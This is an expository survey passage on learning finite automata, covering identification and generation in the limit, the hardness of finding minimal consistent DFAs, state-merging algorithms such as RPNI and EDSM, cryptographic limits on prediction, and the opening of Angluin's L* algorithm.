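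Allowing several guesses at once does not help either. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), the learner outputs a list of k languages and succeeds if the target is among them. If one label may be wrong and the learner doesn't know which, the target could be the language as labelled or any language that differs from it on one string. There are infinitely many such languages, so no list of fixed length k can include them all.

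A class whose languages are further apart does help. If any two candidates differ on at least three strings, the learner can guess the first candidate that disagrees with at most one label. The target always passes this test, while every other candidate eventually disagrees with at least two labels. The languages of DFAs in which each symbol permutes the states, such as the even-a's machine, form such a class, because any two of them differ on infinitely many strings. Assumptions about the errors, such as that they occur at random, can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions another remedy, from Peng and colleagues, who obtain some tolerance of corrupted data by adding traces of the accepting machine's computation to Gold's model, but a black box doesn't provide these traces.

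### Generating strings without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's text, but after each item their algorithm outputs a string instead of guessing a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target language K and has not yet appeared in the text. They prove that one algorithm can do this for any countable list of infinite languages, including the list of all infinite regular languages.

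At step t, the basic method takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a string seen so far. A remaining language is critical if it is a subset of every remaining language before it, so the critical languages form a chain in which each contains the next. The target language K eventually joins this chain permanently, because any earlier language that lacks part of K is discarded once a missing string appears. From then on, the last critical language is either K or a subset of K, so any new string from it is a valid output.

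The algorithm never identifies which language in the chain is K, and the language it uses may be a small part of K that keeps changing. For the even-a's language, a generator could output longer and longer runs of b forever, skipping any that have appeared. Every output would be valid, but nobody could work out from them how the letter a affects membership. Generating valid strings forever therefore doesn't require enough information to build an automaton, which must classify every string. Requiring the generator to cover all of K would not solve this problem. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a generator cannot, in general, converge to producing everything in K that it has not yet seen.

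Generation can also require a great deal of data. Arenas and colleagues study how many examples are enough to generate from any language in a finite family of regular languages, whichever examples appear. In the worst case, this number is doubly exponential in the size of the family. But Mansouri and colleagues show that in such worst-case families, one well-chosen example per language is enough.

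Generation tolerates errors far better than identification does. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, report that for countable collections of languages, including the regular languages, generation remains possible with any finite number of foreign strings in the text, or with infinitely many if their share of the text tends to zero. One wrong label is enough to make T unidentifiable, yet a generator could still learn to produce valid strings of T. This guarantee does not cover a model whose output keeps containing a fixed share of errors. It also does not extend to every uncountable collection, since Bai and colleagues construct one for which a single foreign string makes generation impossible.

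Mansouri and colleagues call generation certifiable if the algorithm can eventually verify that its outputs are valid, and they show that membership queries cannot always make it certifiable. The infinite regular languages are one example. Given any finite record of examples and query answers and any untested string x, the accepted strings in the record, together with all strings longer than both x and everything in the record, form an infinite regular language. This language fits the record but does not contain x, so the generator can never verify that x belongs to K.

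## Finding the smallest automaton that fits given examples

Gold's learner searches through all DFAs, smallest first, and the proof that it succeeds doesn't take the search time into account. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) estimates the number of different n-state DFAs over two letters as 2ⁿn²ⁿ/(n − 1)!. For ten states that is about 3 × 10¹⁷, far too many to try one by one. Much faster methods exist for some sets of examples, but no method is fast on every set unless P = NP.

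### The minimum consistent DFA problem

The input is a finite set of strings to accept, a finite set of strings to reject, and a number k. The question is whether some DFA with at most k states classifies all of these strings correctly. The DFA may accept or reject any other string.

Without the limit k on the number of states, the problem is trivial. A prefix tree acceptor, which has one state for each prefix of an accepted example, fits the data by accepting those examples and nothing else. Limiting the number of states forces the automaton to generalise.

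This problem differs from DFA minimisation, which takes polynomial time. As Pitt and Warmuth explain in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, minimising the prefix tree gives the smallest DFA for exactly the accepted examples, but a much smaller DFA may accept those examples along with unlabelled strings. Suppose ε, b, aa and aba are accepted, and a and ab are rejected. The smallest DFA for exactly those four accepted strings has five states, but a two-state DFA that accepts any string with an even number of a's also fits all six labels.

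### Colouring a graph with states

The problem is in NP, because running a proposed DFA on the examples quickly shows whether it fits them. Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that it is also NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. A short proof by Chenyi Zhang starts from graph colouring, the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) presents a slightly modified version of this proof.

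Take a graph with three vertices in a row, u, v and w, where edge e joins u to v and edge f joins v to w. Each vertex and each edge becomes a symbol. The DFA must accept the empty string and reject u, v and w. For each edge, it must accept one endpoint followed by the edge and reject the other, so it accepts ue and vf but rejects ve and wf. In a table of prefixes against suffixes, a question mark stands for a missing label:

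| prefix | ε | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | ? |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w | 0 | ? | 0 |

The suffix e separates u from v, and f separates v from w. Nothing separates u from w, so they can share a state. Three states are enough: the accepting start state, one state for u and w, and one for v. This corresponds to colouring the graph with two colours. If we add an edge g between u and w, the DFA must also accept ug and reject wg. All three vertices now need different states, so the DFA needs four states and the graph needs three colours.

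The same holds for any graph. If a DFA with K + 1 states fits the sample, its start state is accepting, so at most K states are left for the vertices. The endpoints of an edge never share a state, so colouring vertices by state gives a valid colouring. Conversely, a colouring with K colours gives a DFA with one state per colour plus the start state. A fast algorithm for finding small DFAs would therefore give a fast algorithm for colouring graphs.

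The missing labels make the problem hard. In a complete table, two rows are either equal or different, and the learner only has to count the distinct rows. With gaps, a row can be compatible with two others that conflict with each other, and the learner has to choose which one to group it with. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin showed in 1973 that if the sample contains every string up to some length, the smallest consistent DFA can be found in time polynomial in the size of the sample. According to Pitt and Warmuth, Angluin proved that the problem is NP-hard if even a small fraction of those strings is missing.

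The alphabet in this proof grows with the graph, but the problem is hard even with two letters. Researchers long cited Gold's 1978 paper for the two-letter result. In *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out that Gold's proof is for Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions and can be smaller than DFAs. For example, to recognize the strings over {0, 1} that end in 0, a Mealy machine needs one state and a DFA needs two. Lingg and colleagues give counterexamples to two published adaptations of Gold's proof, then a correct proof for DFAs. The example strings in their proof force the DFA to move through a loop of states as it reads the letter a, with one state for each clause and each variable of a logical formula. From a clause's state, the letter b must lead to the state of a variable that makes the clause true, so a DFA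 of the right size exists only if the formula can be satisfied.

### Settling for an automaton that is nearly smallest

In 1993 Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest possible size, such as its square or even its hundredth power. This also rules out a guarantee of near-minimal size, which would be useful for extraction because a machine with 60 states might be almost as useful as one with 50. The result holds even for a two-letter alphabet. It also holds if the algorithm may output a regular expression or a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same symbol and is sometimes much smaller than any equivalent DFA.

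*Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) compares the result with the size of the sample instead. Let B be the total number of bits in all the example strings. For any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that fit a DFA with B^ε states from samples that need at least B^(1−ε) states. With ε = ¼ and a sample of 10¹² bits, that would be a thousand states versus a billion, though the theorem is asymptotic and does not apply to any particular B. A prefix tree, which memorises the examples, needs at most about B states, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much smaller DFA in the worst case.

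Combined with earlier work by Board and Pitt, this theorem also rules out PAC learning when the learner must output a DFA, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. A stronger result rules it out even when the learner may output a hypothesis of any form, but it assumes that certain ciphers are secure.

### Labelled prefixes and positive examples

A sequence model can label every prefix of a string, for example with next-symbol labels. Such data leave fewer gaps in the table, but finding a small DFA remains hard. Dumitru and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a DFA whose size is polynomial in the smallest possible size, even when the sample consists of all prefixes of a set of binary strings.

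Finding the smallest DFA remains NP-complete even if the sample consists of all prefixes of a single binary string, as when we watch a system through one long run without restarting it. Dumitru and colleagues prove this by joining the strings of a colouring-based sample into one and putting a long block of 0s before each. The limit on states leaves room for only one chain of states that can read such a block, so the DFA has to return to the same state every time, as if it had been reset. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can come close to the minimum for a single string. Their construction does not rule out even an algorithm that always stays within twice the minimum.

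These proofs use only membership bits. They do not cover a learner that also sees the continuation bits of next-symbol labels.

If the data contain only accepted strings, the smallest consistent DFA is useless, because one state that accepts everything always fits. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* therefore sets a maximum number of states n and, among the consistent DFAs within that limit, looks for one that accepts the fewest strings up to length 2n − 2. Take the examples ε, b and aa with n = 2. Only three languages over {a, b} have a DFA with at most two states that accepts all three examples. They contain seven, five and four of the seven strings up to length 2. The method picks the language with four, which is the intended one: strings with an even number of a's.

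With n = 4, however, a DFA can accept exactly the three examples, and the method chooses it. How far the method generalises therefore depends on a limit that the user has to guess. Deciding whether some DFA within the limit accepts at most a given number of short strings is NP-complete. A DFA that minimises this number also has a minimal language, meaning that no other DFA within the limit accepts all the examples and only part of its language. Finding a DFA with a minimal language without minimising the count might be easier, but no one has settled that.

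### Samples that make the search easy

These results concern the worst possible samples. A helpful sample can make the same problem easy, and Oncina and García's 1992 algorithm RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) takes advantage of this.

RPNI builds the prefix tree of the accepted examples and goes through its states in order, shortest prefix first. It tries to merge each state with an earlier one. If the merged state has two transitions on the same symbol, RPNI also merges the states they lead to, and repeats this until the machine is deterministic. It keeps the merge unless the result accepts a string from the rejected examples. In the sample with ε, b, aa and aba accepted and a and ab rejected, the tree has six states, and RPNI proceeds as follows:

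| merge tried | effect | kept? |
|---|---|---|
| a with ε | the machine would accept a | no |
| b with ε | b becomes a loop at the start state | yes |
| aa with ε | a second a leads back to the start state | yes |
| ab with ε | the machine would accept ab | no |
| ab with a | b becomes a loop at state a, and aba joins the start state | yes |

The result is the two-state machine for an even number of a's, found in five attempts without trying other two-state machines.

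The six strings are enough because they form a characteristic sample. Parekh and Honavar (2001), in *Learning DFA from Simple Examples*, give the definition. Take the shortest string that leads to each state, leaving out any state from which acceptance is impossible. Then add each extension of these strings by one symbol, as long as it can still lead to acceptance. For the even-a's machine, this gives ε, a, b, aa and ab. A sample is characteristic if it meets two conditions:

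- Each string on this list that belongs to the language is an accepted example, and each of the others is the beginning of an accepted example. This ensures that every useful transition appears in the prefix tree.
- Whenever the shortest string for a state and another string on the list lead to different states, the sample contains a suffix that separates them, with labels after both. This blocks every wrong merge.

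A DFA with n states has a characteristic sample of roughly n² strings, none longer than 2n − 1 symbols. Given such a sample, RPNI returns the minimal DFA in polynomial time, and adding more correctly labelled strings does not change the result. However, *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) notes that regular languages are not efficiently learnable in this sense when they are represented by nondeterministic automata.

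This does not contradict the NP-hardness results, because a sample designed to encode a colouring problem need not be characteristic for any small DFA. On such a sample, RPNI still quickly returns a DFA that fits, but that DFA may be much larger than necessary. The learner can't check whether its sample is characteristic, because that depends on the unknown target. The six strings above fit both the even-a's language and the 41-state language of the network that is right only up to length 20, but they are characteristic only for the even-a's language.

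### Random machines and exact solvers

Experiments with random machines give some idea of what happens when the sample is neither worst-case nor ideal. Lang (1992), in *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, found that DFAs can be approximately learned from sparse data if both the machine and the training strings are random. The Abbadingo One competition then tested how sparse the data could be. Its organisers generated random machines over two letters and published labelled training strings. To solve a problem, an entrant had to label at least 99% of 1,800 new strings correctly. Entrants solved nine of the twelve problems.

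| states (approx.) | minimum by counting | smallest training set solved | training set unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 542 | 1,521 | none |
| 128 | 1,211 | 7,553 | 4,382 |
| 256 | 2,676 | 19,834 | 11,255 |
| 512 | 5,862 | 60,000 | 32,500 |

The counting minimum follows from the number of possible machines. A label carries at most one bit, so 541 labels are too few to identify one machine among all those with 64 states. At the other end of the table, the 60,000 strings were about 1.4% of the pool from which the organisers drew the training set.

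Rodney Price solved the largest of these problems with evidence-driven state merging (EDSM). It scores each possible merge by the number of matching labels it brings together, and performs the highest-scoring merge first. The order matters because a wrong merge imposes false constraints on all later ones. On 1,000 new problems with about 64 states and 2,000 training strings each, the reference version of EDSM solved 379, while Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm solved 26.

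Random DFAs are unusually easy to infer, however. The organisers decided by coin flip whether each state accepts, so comparing two labels has about an even chance of exposing a wrong merge. In the 32-state machine for strings without 31 a's in a row, only one state rejects, and random strings almost never reach it. A random sample would contain only accepted strings, so state merging would collapse the machine to one state. Success on random DFAs is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on languages whose rules concern rare events.

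An exact search avoids the risk of an early wrong merge. Modern methods translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy it. For each node of the prefix tree and each of k states, a variable records whether the node belongs to that state. The constraints make accepted and rejected strings end in different states and make the transitions deterministic. The search tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the first solution is a smallest DFA. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) contrasts exact search with EDSM, which stops at a local optimum.

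The weakness of this method is that its formula grows with the number and length of the examples. Recent work shrinks the formula by merging equivalent nodes of the prefix tree before the solver starts. Earlier exact methods could handle only small automata. In *Limits of Exact Algorithms For Inference of Minimum Size Finite State Machines*, Oliveira and Edwards gave two search programs an hour per problem and twenty strings of length 30, and both ran into difficulty at about 13 to 15 states. Better solvers can handle larger automata, but they cannot supply information missing from the examples.

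### Learning from a log of network answers

Suppose someone wants to extract an automaton from a log of strings that users gave to a network, with a record of whether the network accepted each one. RPNI will quickly return a DFA that fits the log, but this is guaranteed to be the minimal DFA for the network's language N only if the log contains a characteristic sample for N. Nobody can ensure that it does. Parekh and Honavar construct such a sample by listing the states of the target DFA and the suffixes that separate them, so anyone who could do this for a network would already have the automaton.

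Parekh and Honavar also prove that random examples are enough if strings that can be described briefly, given the target DFA, are much more likely to appear than others. The characteristic strings have such short descriptions, so a sample of polynomial size will probably contain them all. But this assumes examples tailored to the target, and users don't choose their inputs that way. If the log contains only text that a language model generated, there are no rejected strings to block any merge, so RPNI merges everything into a single state that accepts every string over the symbols in the log. A learner that can still run the network can get the missing examples by querying it, which is the idea behind Angluin's L* algorithm.

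Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose the network's only mistake on the even-a's language is to reject aa. With the same six strings as before in the log, RPNI now has ε, b and aba as accepted examples and a, ab and aa as rejected ones. It again makes b a loop at the start state, but it can no longer merge ab with a, because the merged machine would accept aa. The final machine accepts only strings built from the blocks b and aba. It accepts 1,278 of the 524,288 strings of length 20 with an even number of a's.

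The result is wrong whether the aim is to learn the intended language T or N, which differs from T only on aa and has a minimal DFA with five states. It is far from T and almost as far from N. The six strings were characteristic for T but are not for N, so the guarantee covers neither language. With a characteristic sample for N, RPNI would return the five-state DFA, including the error on aa.

More data can make the damage from wrong labels worse if the aim is to recover T. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, and the learner considers merging two nodes that represent the same state of T. Each comparison of two labels then produces a false conflict about 2% of the time, and a single conflict blocks the merge. The probability of wrongly refusing the merge is 18% with 10 comparisons and 86% with 100. EDSM relies most on merges with many comparisons,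 which are the ones wrong labels are most likely to block.

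## Why predicting a small automaton can be as hard as breaking a cipher

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a DFA close in size to the smallest one that fits a sample. Predicting the labels of new strings doesn't require finding a DFA, since some other program could predict them. But Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that even efficient prediction is impossible from random examples alone, unless certain well-known ciphers are easy to break.

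### Finding a DFA and predicting its labels

A learning problem can be hard only because of the form the answer must take. Kearns and Valiant's example is a rule that joins two conjunctions with "or", such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". Learning such rules is NP-hard if the learner has to output a rule of the same form. But multiplying out the example gives an equivalent rule:

(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄)

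Rules of this form are easy to learn. The learner starts with every possible two-part clause and deletes those that some accepted example violates.

Pitt and Warmuth's theorem left open whether another kind of model, such as a neural network, could efficiently learn to predict the labels of any small DFA. Kearns and Valiant ruled this out for every kind of hypothesis that can be evaluated in polynomial time. Their result even covers weak learners, which only have to beat a coin flip by 1/p(n), where p is some polynomial and n is the length of the strings.

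The obstacle is computation time rather than a lack of data. The number of DFAs with s states over two letters is at most exponential in s log s, so a polynomial number of random examples is enough to rule out, with high probability, every such DFA with a substantial error. Gold's exhaustive search would then find one with a small error, but it would take far too long.

### Hiding a secret key in an automaton

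In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the key for decrypting them secret. An eavesdropper can encrypt her own messages to produce as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If she could learn this function from examples, she could read other people's messages. The function has a short description, because Alice can compute it with her key.

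Kearns and Valiant turn the RSA cipher into a learning problem. With unrealistically small numbers, it works as follows:

1. Alice multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes N = 33 and the exponent e = 3. Her secret exponent is d = 7. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo N, returns the original number.
2. The message x = 5 becomes 5³ = 125, which leaves the remainder 26 on division by 33. The ciphertext is 26.
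3. The learner's string consists of 26 and its repeated squares modulo 33 (16, 25, 31 and so on), followed by N and e, all in binary.
4. The label is the last bit of x, which is 1 because 5 is odd.

With the secret exponent, the label is easy to compute. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, decryption multiplies the first three numbers in the list, and 26 × 16 × 25 leaves the remainder 5. The list of squares reduces decryption to a single product but gives the eavesdropper no new information, because she could compute the squares herself.

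If an efficient learner could predict these labels slightly better than chance, an attacker could use it to break RSA. The attacker needs to know only N and e to generate examples, train the learner on them, and predict the last bit of other people's messages. Alexi and colleagues had already proved that any such advantage in predicting the last bit is enough to recover the whole message.

A small DFA can compute the label. A circuit of logarithmic depth can multiply the chosen numbers, and any such circuit can be written as a Boolean formula of polynomial size. A DFA reads its input once, from left to right, but evaluating the formula may require the bits in another order. A reduction by Pitt and Warmuth solves this by repeating the input many times in one long string. The DFA picks out one bit from each copy, and its state records how far the calculation has got. All the accepted strings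 have the same length, so the DFA is acyclic, except that its dead state for rejected strings loops to itself.

A second version of the proof replaces RSA with squaring modulo N, where N is a Blum integer, the product of two different primes that each leave the remainder 3 on division by 4. For example, when N is 33, 5² and 16² both leave the remainder 25, and the difference 16 − 5 = 11 is a factor of 33. Anyone who can take square roots modulo N can factor N by squaring a random number and computing a root of the result, because about half the time the two numbers reveal a factor. An efficient learner for small acyclic DFAs could therefore be used to factor Blum integers. A third version uses the problem of deciding whether a number is a square modulo N.

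These theorems describe how the difficulty of prediction grows with the size of the automaton, and the hard automata are very large. For a 2,048-bit N, Kearns and Valiant's RSA strings are about 4.2 million bits long before the construction repeats them. The result rules out a method that is efficient for all polynomial-size DFAs, but it is not evidence that a typical 50-state machine is hard to predict.

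### Hardness without factoring

If factoring turned out to be easy, these proofs would no longer show that prediction is hard. Researchers have since found three other arguments for the same conclusion. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) reviews them.

The argument starts from local pseudorandom generators, which expand a seed of n hidden random bits into a much longer string. Each output bit is computed by applying a fixed rule to k seed bits, where k is a constant and the positions of those bits are random and public. The argument relies on the assumption that, for a suitable rule, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish the output from coin flips.

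A learner for small DFAs would provide such an algorithm. Suppose each example encodes a list of k positions and its label is the corresponding output bit. If the labels come from the generator, the seed, which plays the role of Alice's key, can be built into a small DFA that labels every example correctly, so the learner can predict new labels better than chance. If the labels are coin flips, no learner can do better than chance. Testing the learner's predictions on fresh examples therefore distinguishes the two cases.

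Another argument for hardness uses random k-SAT. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of k conditions of the form "x is true" or "x is false" to hold. A random formula with enough clauses almost certainly has no solution, but the assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify this for typical formulas. The last argument, which uses sparse parity with noise, is based on the assumption that hidden bits are hard to recover from equations that each give the parity of a few of them when some equations are wrong.

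Both of these assumptions imply that DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or", are hard to learn. Another reduction by Pitt and Warmuth extends this hardness to DFAs, and a simple translation extends it to regular expressions, which describe languages using alternatives, concatenation and repetition. For example, the formula "(x₁ and not x₃) or x₂" becomes the expression 1(0|1)0 | (0|1)1(0|1), where the bar means "or". A learner for short regular expressions would therefore also learn short DNF formulas.

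Attias and colleagues combine their own results with earlier ones. In this summary, "hard" means that no polynomial-time learner exists under at least one of the assumptions, whatever the form of its hypothesis:

| The language has a small | random examples, any distribution | random examples, uniform distribution | with membership queries, any distribution | with membership queries, uniform distribution |
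|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | hard | hard | tractable | tractable |
| nondeterministic automaton (NFA) | hard | hard | hard | open |
| regular expression | hard | hard | hard | open |
| regular expression with intersection or complement | hard | hard | hard | hard |

The results in the first column have the broadest support because they all follow from the number-theoretic assumptions, and also from each of the three newer assumptions on its own. The hardness results for DFAs, NFAs and plain regular expressions under the uniform distribution depend on the assumption about local generators alone.

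DFAs, NFAs and regular expressions all describe exactly the regular languages, but only DFAs can be learned from queries in polynomial time. This is because "polynomial" is relative to the size of the description. A short regular expression can specify that the tenth symbol from the end is an a, but the smallest DFA for that language has 1,024 states. Moving the a one place further from the end adds a few characters to the expression and doubles the number of states. Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns DFAs from queries, takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be exponential in the length of the expression.

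### When queries do not help

In Kearns and Valiant's proof, an attacker gives the learner random examples, which she produces by encrypting messages. But if the learner queries a ciphertext of its own choice, she can't answer without decrypting it, so the proof fails for learners that can make membership queries.

*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) repairs the argument with a stronger kind of encryption. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may have any ciphertexts decrypted before she receives the one she must break. She can use those decryptions to answer a learner's queries. Naor and Yung had constructed a system that withstands such attacks, so a class of automata that can express the system's decryption function is hard to predict even with queries. Under the three number-theoretic assumptions, this applies to NFAs, to finite intersections and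 unions of DFAs, and to constant-depth threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant describe as simplified neural networks.

The hardness argument fails for single DFAs when the learner can make queries, because the input contains repeated copies. A learner can query a string whose copies disagree, which doesn't correspond to any ciphertext. The attacker could still answer if the target rejected every such string, but a small DFA can't do that. To check that two 20-bit copies are equal, it would need a different state for each possible first copy, more than a million in all. Twenty small DFAs can make the check together, each comparing one bit position, which is why intersections of DFAs remain hard to learn. A single small DFA's answers on mismatched strings depend on the key, and L* can exploit those answers.

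Angluin and Kharitonov point out that DFAs become hard to learn again if the learner may query only strings from a restricted set. A learner could face this restriction if the network sits behind an interface that refuses malformed input. Even without such a filter, the informative queries may be strings quite unlike the training data, and the network's answers on those strings are weaker evidence about T.

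Angluin and Kharitonov also show that queries can be useless even when they are allowed. They start with any CNF formula, which joins several "or" clauses with "and", and add clauses that require every input to carry a valid digital signature. The input also includes a record of the signature check, so that a CNF formula can verify it. The random examples are already signed, but the learner can't forge signatures for new inputs, so the answer to any query about a new input is "reject" whatever the original formula is. They conclude that, if sufficiently secure one-way functions exist, CNF formulas are either learnable without queries or not learnable even with them, apart from a technical limit on how complex the formulas and distributions may be. The same holds for DNF formulas, because negating a CNF formula gives a DNF formula. Attias and colleagues use the DNF result to show that regular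 expressions are hard to learn with queries.

### The network as its own description

Anyone who can run a network indefinitely can already predict its answers. Kearns and Valiant consider a learning problem essentially solved once the learner has an accurate hypothesis that is easy to evaluate, and the network itself is such a hypothesis for N. Their theorem therefore matters most to someone who has only a log of answers. Someone who owns the network and wants an automaton needs to translate one description into another, which is a different problem.

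A compact network may have no compact equivalent DFA. A small threshold circuit can check whether the two halves of a 40-bit string are equal, while a DFA needs over a million states. Attias and colleagues argue that learning depends on how long a language's description is and little on whether the language is regular, since any predictor restricted to strings of one length defines a finite and therefore regular language.

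L* may therefore take time exponential in the size of the network. No other query method can be efficient for all small networks either, because Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem covers constant-depth threshold circuits. Any guarantee of efficient extraction has to be stated in terms of the size of the minimal DFA, which nobody knows in advance.

These results leave open whether ordinary trained networks are hard to predict. Training on random examples is a learning algorithm, so the same theorems apply to it if it runs in polynomial time. Such training can't in general teach a network to decrypt RSA from labelled ciphertexts, though a network could still do so if someone wrote the key into its weights. The hard cases in the proofs are therefore networks that someone has constructed, and training might never produce them.

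### Next-symbol labels do not remove the difficulty

Next-symbol labels, which a language model can provide for every prefix, give a learner more information than a single accept-or-reject label per string. In a 2023 workshop paper, Bhattamishra and colleagues argued that these labels make polynomial-time learning possible. They withdrew that claim in 2025 and proved that polynomial-time learning is impossible even with these labels, assuming that the problems behind Kearns and Valiant's theorem are hard.

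Their proof hides an ordinary learning problem inside one with next-symbol labels. Let A be a DFA that accepts only strings of length n over {0, 1}. They construct a new DFA for strings of length n + 1, which accepts a string u followed by a bit b if A accepts u or if b is 1. Suppose A accepts 01 and 10 but rejects 00 and 11. The new DFA accepts all three-bit strings that end in 1, together with 010 and 100. For the accepted string 001, the labels are:

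| prefix | can 0 follow? | can 1 follow? | accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table for the string 011 is the same except that a 0 can follow 01. Eleven of the twelve labels are the same for every accepted string that ends in 1. The other label, whether a 0 can follow the first n symbols, shows whether A accepts those symbols.

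Bhattamishra and colleagues build the new DFA by redirecting every premature dead end in A to a chain of extra states. The chain counts the remaining symbols and accepts if the last one is 1. As a result, no prefix shorter than n reveals that A can no longer accept. The construction adds at most n + 1 states.

We can now convert ordinary labelled examples of A into next-symbol examples by appending a 1 to each string, filling in the labels that never vary, and setting the one that does according to whether A accepts the original string. The resulting strings are all accepted, as the next-symbol setting requires. An efficient learner for that setting would therefore learn to predict whether A accepts a string, with no more errors than it makes on the padded strings. Since predicting A is hard, learning from next-symbol labels is hard too.

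The result also holds if the learner receives rejected strings with the same kinds of labels. It covers the continuation bits that the NP-hardness proofs for labelled prefixes left out, but it relies on a cryptographic assumption. Because it does not depend on the form of the hypothesis, it applies both to a neural network trained on these labels and to an algorithm that outputs a DFA. Next-symbol labels can still help with particular languages, but they don't make DFAs as a class efficiently learnable from random strings.

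### What the assumptions are worth in December 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a well-known hardness assumption, failed in October 2026. It stated that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with three conditions per clause has a solution, requires time exponential in the number of variables n. OpenAI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and so did Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their support, but Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they may still be true.

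The new algorithms do not affect Pitt and Warmuth's NP-hardness theorem on finding small DFAs, because the theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP and the algorithms do not run in polynomial time. For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. This bound grows more slowly than any exponential 2ᶜⁿ with c > 0 but far faster than any polynomial. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would fall to n/2 only at n = 2²⁵⁶.

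The algorithm doesn't help the SAT solvers that search for small DFAs either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

The version of the random k-SAT assumption used to prove that DFAs are hard to learn also survives, though by a smaller margin, because it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The new algorithms refute any version that rules out subexponential-time algorithms, since an algorithm that decides whether any k-SAT formula has a solution can certify that a random one has none, and they do this in subexponential time.

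Each output bit of a local generator depends on only k bits of the seed, so the search for a seed that matches a given output can be written as a k-SAT formula with n variables. The new algorithms can therefore also distinguish the output from coin flips in subexponential time, but not in polynomial time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions an attack on random k-SAT refutation, local generators or noisy parity, which is only weak evidence that the assumptions are true.

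Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on a classical computer. *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rousseau, 2026) uses the method behind the ETH refutations to factor an n-bit number N in at most Cₖ2ⁿᐟᵏ steps for every k, where the constant Cₖ depends on k. This improves on the previous deterministic bound of about N^(1/5), but it is not polynomial in n. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports progress against 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that rumours of a much faster factoring method circulated in November without evidence.

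A fast factoring algorithm would refute all three of Kearns and Valiant's assumptions, since anyone who knows the factors of N can decrypt RSA and recognise squares. DFAs would still be hard to predict from random examples under any of the three newer assumptions. Only the hardness results for regular expressions with intersection or complement, where the learner has membership queries and the distribution is uniform, would lose their sole support. A proof that P = NP would remove every hardness result in the table.

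## Angluin's minimally adequate teacher and the L* algorithm

Under the assumptions behind Kearns and Valiant's theorem, no efficient learner can predict every small DFA from random examples. Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) presents L*, an algorithm that learns by asking questions instead and finds the minimal DFA exactly in polynomial time. Her proof assumes a good deal about the source of the answers, but nothing about ciphers or about P and NP.

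### Two kinds of question

Angluin called this source a "minimally adequate teacher". The teacher knows a regular language L. It correctly answers membership queries, which ask whether a string is in L, and equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly L. When the DFA is wrong, the teacher may return any counterexample, however long or unhelpful. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, counts a method as successful only if it works whichever counterexamples the teacher returns. A "yes" to an equivalence query tells the learner that it has finished, which a learner in Gold's model can never find out.

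### The observation table

L* records the answers to its membership queries in a finite part of the infinite table of prefixes against suffixes. It keeps a set S of prefixes and a set E of suffixes, each initially containing only the empty string. The finite table has a row for each string in S and for each string in S followed by one more symbol, and a column for each suffix in E. L* fills each entry by making a membership query.

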